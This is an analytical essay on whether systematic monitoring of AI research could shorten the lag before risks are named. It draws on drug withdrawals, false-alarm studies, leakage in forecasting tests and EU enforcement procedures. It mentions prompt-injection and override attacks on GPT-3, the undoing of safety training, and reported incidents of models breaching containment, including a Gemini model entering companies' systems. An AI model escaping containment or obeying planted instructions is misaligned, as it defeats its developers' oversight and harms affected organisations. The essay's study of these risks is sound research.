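Error rates depend on the task and on how clearly people can define it. The two models that classified safety papers for Silva and Oduro agreed 85% of the time, but this doesn't measure their accuracy, because both models can make the same mistake. Whether a paper describes a new ability that could be dangerous is presumably harder to judge than whether it is about safety, since the paper may not mention the danger.

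Researchers already use language models to process large literatures. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) used a small DeepSeek model to help analyse more than 8,500 publications on AI in sustainability research. The editors had chosen the eight subject areas beforehand, and specialists then reworked the chapters. Sorting papers into known subjects is easier than noticing a subject that nobody has listed.

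Other uses are still mostly proposals. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) goes through the stages of a scan and suggests where AI could help, such as finding sources, detecting anomalies in health data and summarising reports. In its proposal, people set the priorities and check what the AI produces.

In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was asked for types of weak signal that could give early warning of an outbreak. Its answer included more emergency department visits with fever, posts about symptoms on social media and unusual bird deaths. It gave a practically identical answer when asked for signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak. Current models are much stronger, so this is only weak evidence of how they would answer. But it illustrates a possible weakness in using models to search for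 something new, which is that they may give the most familiar answer.

In the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers discovered that somebody had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. Both apparently reached the workshop, though most suggestions did not. The panel examined them more strictly than the others, and neither made the final 15. Even under equal treatment, two average issues out of 35 would both miss the list about a third of the time, so the result is not evidence that AI suggestions are worse.

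### When the warning is already in print

In drug safety, years can pass between a published warning and a drug's withdrawal. Among the 462 withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the median time from the first reported harm to the first withdrawal was 6 years, and a quarter took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a median of about one year, so the figure depends a good deal on which drugs researchers include and which report they count as first.

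Reading the literature more closely would remove only part of this delay. A report that one patient fell ill after taking a drug seldom proves that the drug caused the illness, so regulators may reasonably wait for more evidence. Regulators in different countries also reach different decisions. Of the 462 products, 39% were withdrawn in only one country and 9% worldwide. Some of this variation may reflect where each drug was sold, which Onakpoya and colleagues could not check, but they also blame inconsistent enforcement.

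The study covers only drugs that regulators or manufacturers eventually withdrew, a small minority of those approved. It therefore cannot show how many early reports were about drugs that turned out to be acceptable. Withdrawing every drug after its first bad report would have been right for all 462 drugs in the study, but it would also have removed many useful medicines.

The European Environment Agency found a similar pattern in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume study of environmental and health hazards. The first volume, from 2001, contains 14 case studies. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came, and what regulators and other responsible bodies then did or failed to do. According to the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, the preface concluded that a lack of political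 will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

The conclusion is plausible, but the selection of cases favours it. Every case in the first volume had an early warning but no preventive action. The volume leaves out hazards that caused harm without any warning, where missing information would matter most.

### How many warnings are false?

The first volume also included no false alarms, although its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest some. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume (2013) with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 alleged cases of unnecessary regulation, mostly from a few publications. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

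Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found only four that qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. They excluded the rest for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

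Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised the 2007 study behind this count. Cox welcomed the attempt to test precaution against evidence but objected that it used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how uncertain cases are treated. It is about 5% (four of 88) as counted, but would be 38% (about 33 of 88) if every undecided case proved to be a false alarm.

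The 88 cases came from a search for alleged mistakes, not from a list of warnings, so neither percentage is the share of all warnings that are false. The definition also leaves out many alarms that would waste a monitoring team's time. For example, a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The link was false and the paper caused great public concern, but the case does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

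How many false alarms people should tolerate depends on what they do in response. If a warning is right with probability *p*, acting on it costs *C* and acting on a correct warning prevents harm worth *H*, then acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If a possible harm would cost £1 million, a £10,000 follow-up test that would let people prevent it is worthwhile when more than one warning in 100 is right. A £500,000 restriction is worthwhile only when more than half of warnings are right. The swine flu response caused some deaths, whereas checking a false alert from a literature search might take a reader ten minutes. A monitoring team can therefore accept far more false alarms than a regulator can, provided its alerts lead first to further checks and not directly to restrictions.

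## Would monitoring have shortened the lag in these five cases?

Monitoring would probably have shortened the lag for some of the risks, more often by months than by years. A team that read every new paper could not have named the risks of code or persuasion sooner, because somebody had already named them by the time each ability appeared. The team might have gained more time on in-context learning, chain of thought and planted instructions. These are estimates from known dates, because nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question.

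### A fair test

To avoid hindsight, a fair test has to keep readers from knowing which papers became famous. It could work like this:

1. The organisers choose a series of past dates, such as every January from 2017 to 2023. For each date they collect what was public then, in the version people could read at the time.
2. Readers screen the whole collection or a random sample of it, including the many abilities that came to nothing.
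3. For each date, the readers write down which abilities could do harm, what the harm would be and how likely they think it is.
4. Judges check which of these harms somebody named or demonstrated within the next three years.

The lead time of a correct flag is the time from the flag to the date somebody actually named the risk. Suppose the readers flag 40 abilities, six of which become recognised risks, and miss four others. Then 15% of their flags are right and they catch 60% of the risks. On the storm forecasters' index they score 6 / (6 + 34 + 4), or 14%, well below the 25% pass mark. A typical lead time of a year might still justify the 34 wrong flags, but two weeks would not. A crude rule, such as flagging the most discussed papers, should go through the same test to show whether careful reading added anything.

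*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that information about the future can leak into a test like this. The paper is about models that forecast events, but some of the same problems could affect human readers. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who is asked this in 2025, and knows that the organisers already have the answer, can deduce that it is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a reader who finds a paper on translation in a small pile about AI risk can guess that it was included for a reason.

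Search engines can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched pages from before December 2018 for "wuhan", the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally known only with the pandemic. They suggest searching a dated archive with simple word matching or older software.

### Asking a model that knows the ending

A current language model could quickly screen years of papers for signs of danger, but its training data includes a great deal about prompt injection. It might flag the WebGPT paper because of that later material, so its success would be little evidence of what a reader in 2021 could have seen.

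Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not reliably work. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They told it to act as if its knowledge stopped at or before the year of the event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. A plain instruction worked 72% of the time. The best prompt, which made the model restate the limit and recall relevant facts from before it, worked about 90% of the time. Success rates for the same two prompts fell to 39% and 59% when later events affected the answer only indirectly. Judging whether an ability from 2020 looked dangerous is probably closer to this harder task.

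Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. In Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, the leaked forecast is a mixture:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *y*

Here *h* is the honest forecast, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *w* is the strength of the leak. The leak shrinks the squared error to (1 − *w*)² times that of the honest forecast. Suppose a reader with only the knowledge of 2020 would have given a 10% chance that people would soon hijack language models with planted text. This did happen, so the squared error of that forecast is 0.9², or 0.81. If *w* is one half, the forecast rises to 55% and the error falls to 0.20, so a half-strength leak removes three quarters of the error. The distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered well, which are also the cases where an early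 warning would have been most valuable.

The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, but four of the five still failed the check because models also have more legitimate information about the period near their cutoff. Measuring a leak requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model that was not trained on data from that period.

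A cleaner approach is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this and tests the model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, since a correct answer about a later event suggests that later text got into the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with successive cutoffs. When one model's training data included later text, its Sharpe ratio, which compares investment returns with risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. But each model in the series was trained on only about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), far fewer than a leading model, and a model trained on so little text might judge research papers poorly.

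In the safest test, readers and models would register their flags every month, starting now, and judges would score them years later. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of live test the gold standard, though it is too slow for quick comparisons. It also cannot show what a monitor would have noticed in 2020.

### The nearest published tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 test forecasts made from the AI literature available at past dates, but the forecasts are of what researchers will study next, not of what might go wrong. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and used the first year to predict the second. Its best method explained only 17% of the variation in how each topic's share of papers changed. The paper tried only simple methods on this task, so better ones may exist.

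Another of their tasks is closer to the problem of abilities that are harmless until somebody combines them. Given a new paper, a program has to predict which older papers later researchers will cite alongside it. If ten older papers were correct, the best method would typically place about two of them in its top ten. A monitor's task would be harder, because it would also have to work out which combinations were dangerous.

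Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested models on 52 topics at 12 monthly dates. For each topic and date, they gave the models the earlier papers and asked for five research ideas, then looked for matching papers over roughly the next four months. With a summary of the earlier papers, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had at least one idea that matched a later paper 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger GPT-4.1. But the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were broader, and a broad idea is easier to match. A test of warnings would have the same weakness, because a warning like "Someone may misuse this model" will nearly always come true. A warning should therefore count only if it names the ability and the harm.

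### Replaying the five cases

The figures below are estimates based on reasoning, not measurements. They assume a reader who sees each signal on the day it appears, understands it and publishes a warning at once, so they show the most time that monitoring could have saved. The table covers the eight risks that people named late and gives all figures in months.

| Risk | Actual lag | Most saved by reading papers | Most saved by also reading forums | Most saved once the other pieces were public |
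|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with its own aim | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Extremist propaganda | 19 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Undoing safety training | 56 | 56 | 56 | 11 |
| Written reasoning is not the real cause of the answer | 25 | 18 | 25 | 9 |
| Written reasoning makes models more capable of harm | 41 | 34 | 41 | 23 |
| People can no longer read the reasoning | 39 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A user's text overrides the developer's | 28 | a few days | a few days | a few days |
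| Planted instructions | 14 | 14 | 14 | 5 |

The last column, with a median of 7 months, is the most realistic because it counts only from when readers also had the other facts that made the risk plausible, such as GPT-3's skill at imitation or the first public plan to oversee models through their written thoughts.

**In-context learning.** The reinforcement-learning papers of 2016 and the GPT-2 results were public, and nothing earlier appeared on forums. The lag for undoing safety training was 56 months, but eliminating it would have required a reader in 2019 to foresee both the safety training and the way around it. A monitor covering several fields would more likely have brought a smaller gain, by alerting safety researchers to the 2016 results long before 2020, when many of them took similar results for a discovery.

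**Chain of thought.** Monitoring forums would have shortened the lag most in this case. Someone monitoring papers would first have seen the trick in February 2021, seven months after the players found it, in a paper that gave examples but no measurements. If they missed that paper, the next one appeared nine months later. Someone reading the forums would have known about the trick in July 2020, but would have had to explain why better multiplication was dangerous.

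**Tool use.** OpenAI named the risk of harmful side effects in the WebGPT paper itself, so there was no lag to shorten. A reader could have recognized the risk of planted instructions by connecting WebGPT with the attacks on GPT-3 as soon as those became public, five months before anyone published the idea. Monitoring would have done almost nothing to reveal the override attack itself sooner, since no public account of it seems to exist from before September 2022. An afternoon of testing, spent trying to make GPT-3 products misbehave, might have revealed it two years earlier.

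**Code.** Monitoring could not have led anyone to name these risks sooner. The warning about running generated code appeared in a description of methods, and monitoring might have brought it to more people's attention. It could also have prompted earlier tests, although the models of the time were too weak for the results to be alarming.

**Persuasion.** Monitoring would again not have shortened the lag. Someone monitoring only papers would have missed Kokotajlo's forum post and might later have believed they had discovered the risk themselves. They could have helped most by asking for experiments, because GPT-3 may have been able to change people's attitudes up to two years before anyone measured the effect properly.

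### How many flags would be right?

Replaying these five cases leaves out the papers that would have looked just as suspicious but turned out not to matter. Suppose 20,000 papers come out each month and 10 of them matter. A screen that catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones. Only about 4% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies 99% of all papers correctly.

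A second reading improves this more if the second reader doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical second reader who keeps 90% of the right flags and, if independent of the first, rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| After an independent second reading | 8 | 10 | 45% |
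| After a second reader who rejects only 75% of the wrong flags | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| After an independent second reading, if only one paper a month matters | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |

The third row shows what might happen if the second reader were a similar language model that made many of the same mistakes. The last row may be closer to the truth than the second, since the signals behind the fifteen risks came from about a dozen documents over seven years. Each reader also misses some of the papers that matter, and about 19% of them are lost after two readings.

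For a monitor of this kind, reducing wrong flags helps more than raising the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds one correct flag a month and leaves the share of flags that are correct at about 5%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% removes 180 wrong flags a month and raises that share to 31%.

### Do warnings cost more than they save?

Reading the 209 flags from the first screen, at ten minutes each, takes about 35 hours a month. If a specialist needs two days to test each of the 18 flags that survive the second reading, testing takes 36 working days a month, or nearly two full-time jobs. Those salaries are trivial beside the cost of a leading model, but few people can do such tests, and they could spend the time on risks that are already known. It would make sense to start with the flags that somebody can check in an hour.

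False alarms may also make people stop listening. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating when it withheld GPT-2, though it is hard to say whether the episode made them more sceptical of later warnings. Even a good monitor will sometimes be wrong several times in a row. If 45% of its alerts are right, there is a 9% chance that the next four will all be wrong. The best protection is probably to attach a probability to each alert and publish the track record. If a team gives alerts a 20% chance of being right and about one in five is, the other four don't show that the team exaggerated. But this will not help much with readers who see only the headline.

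Warnings can also advertise a dangerous ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". This objection seems weaker for a monitor that reads public papers than for a laboratory, because the monitor reveals no secret experiments. But a good warning still adds information, because it connects facts that an attacker may not have put together. The first paper on planted instructions gave ideas to attackers as well as defenders.

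Keeping a newly found capability secret also has limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after developers have released a system. By then, many users may be close to finding the same thing. Telling the developer first is a compromise, but Preamble's private report of the override attack left everyone else building on GPT-3 uninformed for four months. A fixed deadline for publication would limit that delay. Private notice achieves less for a model with public weights, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

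### Who would receive a warning?

The European Union has the most formal procedure. In June 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One of them is Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the first paper on planted instructions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules.

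Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of the members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must approve the alert. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. If the Office asks for more information, the alert is not complete until that information arrives. The Office can act by demanding information from the developer, testing the model or requesting safeguards.

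This procedure is better suited to reporting a dangerous model than a worrying paper. An alert must include contact details for the model's developer, so a new prompting trick would probably qualify only after somebody had shown its effect on a particular model. Panel members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so searching the literature unprompted is apparently unpaid.

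The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, when the Commission would not yet have full investigative powers. But the panel did not exist until June 2026, so it could not issue alerts for the first ten months of that year.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which they lost control of models. The Office asked the companies about every breach of containment and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account, from November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. The questions came after the harm, so they show that the panel can assist an investigation but not that it can give early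 warning. A special meeting on 9 October came closer to early warning, since the Commission says it also covered technical developments in monitorability and self-improving AI.

The law's reach is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes legal experts asking how far the EU's powers extend, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

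A warning about a general technique would fit more easily into the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD support. Bengio and colleagues began publishing interim "Key Updates" in 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The updates reach many governments at once, but no government has to respond to them, and there is little public evidence of what any government did with the first update.

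National institutes can test a suspicion themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute did in 2026 with experts' concerns about oversight. But outsiders who send that institute a warning have no equivalent of the EU's two-week deadline.

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model reaches a stated ability, it will have certain safeguards in place or else delay release or further development. Karnofsky calls these abilities tripwires and reserves them for threats such as those with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage. The six proposed tripwires include much cheaper mass persuasion and much faster discovery of software flaws. In-context learning, chain of thought and tool use are not on the list, so a warning about one of them would matter mainly by changing how a company tests for the listed abilities. For instance, the company might retest an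 old model with a new prompting method.

Published research can also influence which abilities a company watches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they cover the risks described in the literature. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, was monitoring biological and cyber threats and planned to consider manipulation later. It received 25% for its coverage, with a recommendation to cite at least one document to explain its initial list.

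Three developers adopted stronger safeguards for biological risks in 2025, which is the clearest evidence that such commitments can lead to action. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories that April, so it no longer had a threshold for acting on even a well-founded warning about persuasion.
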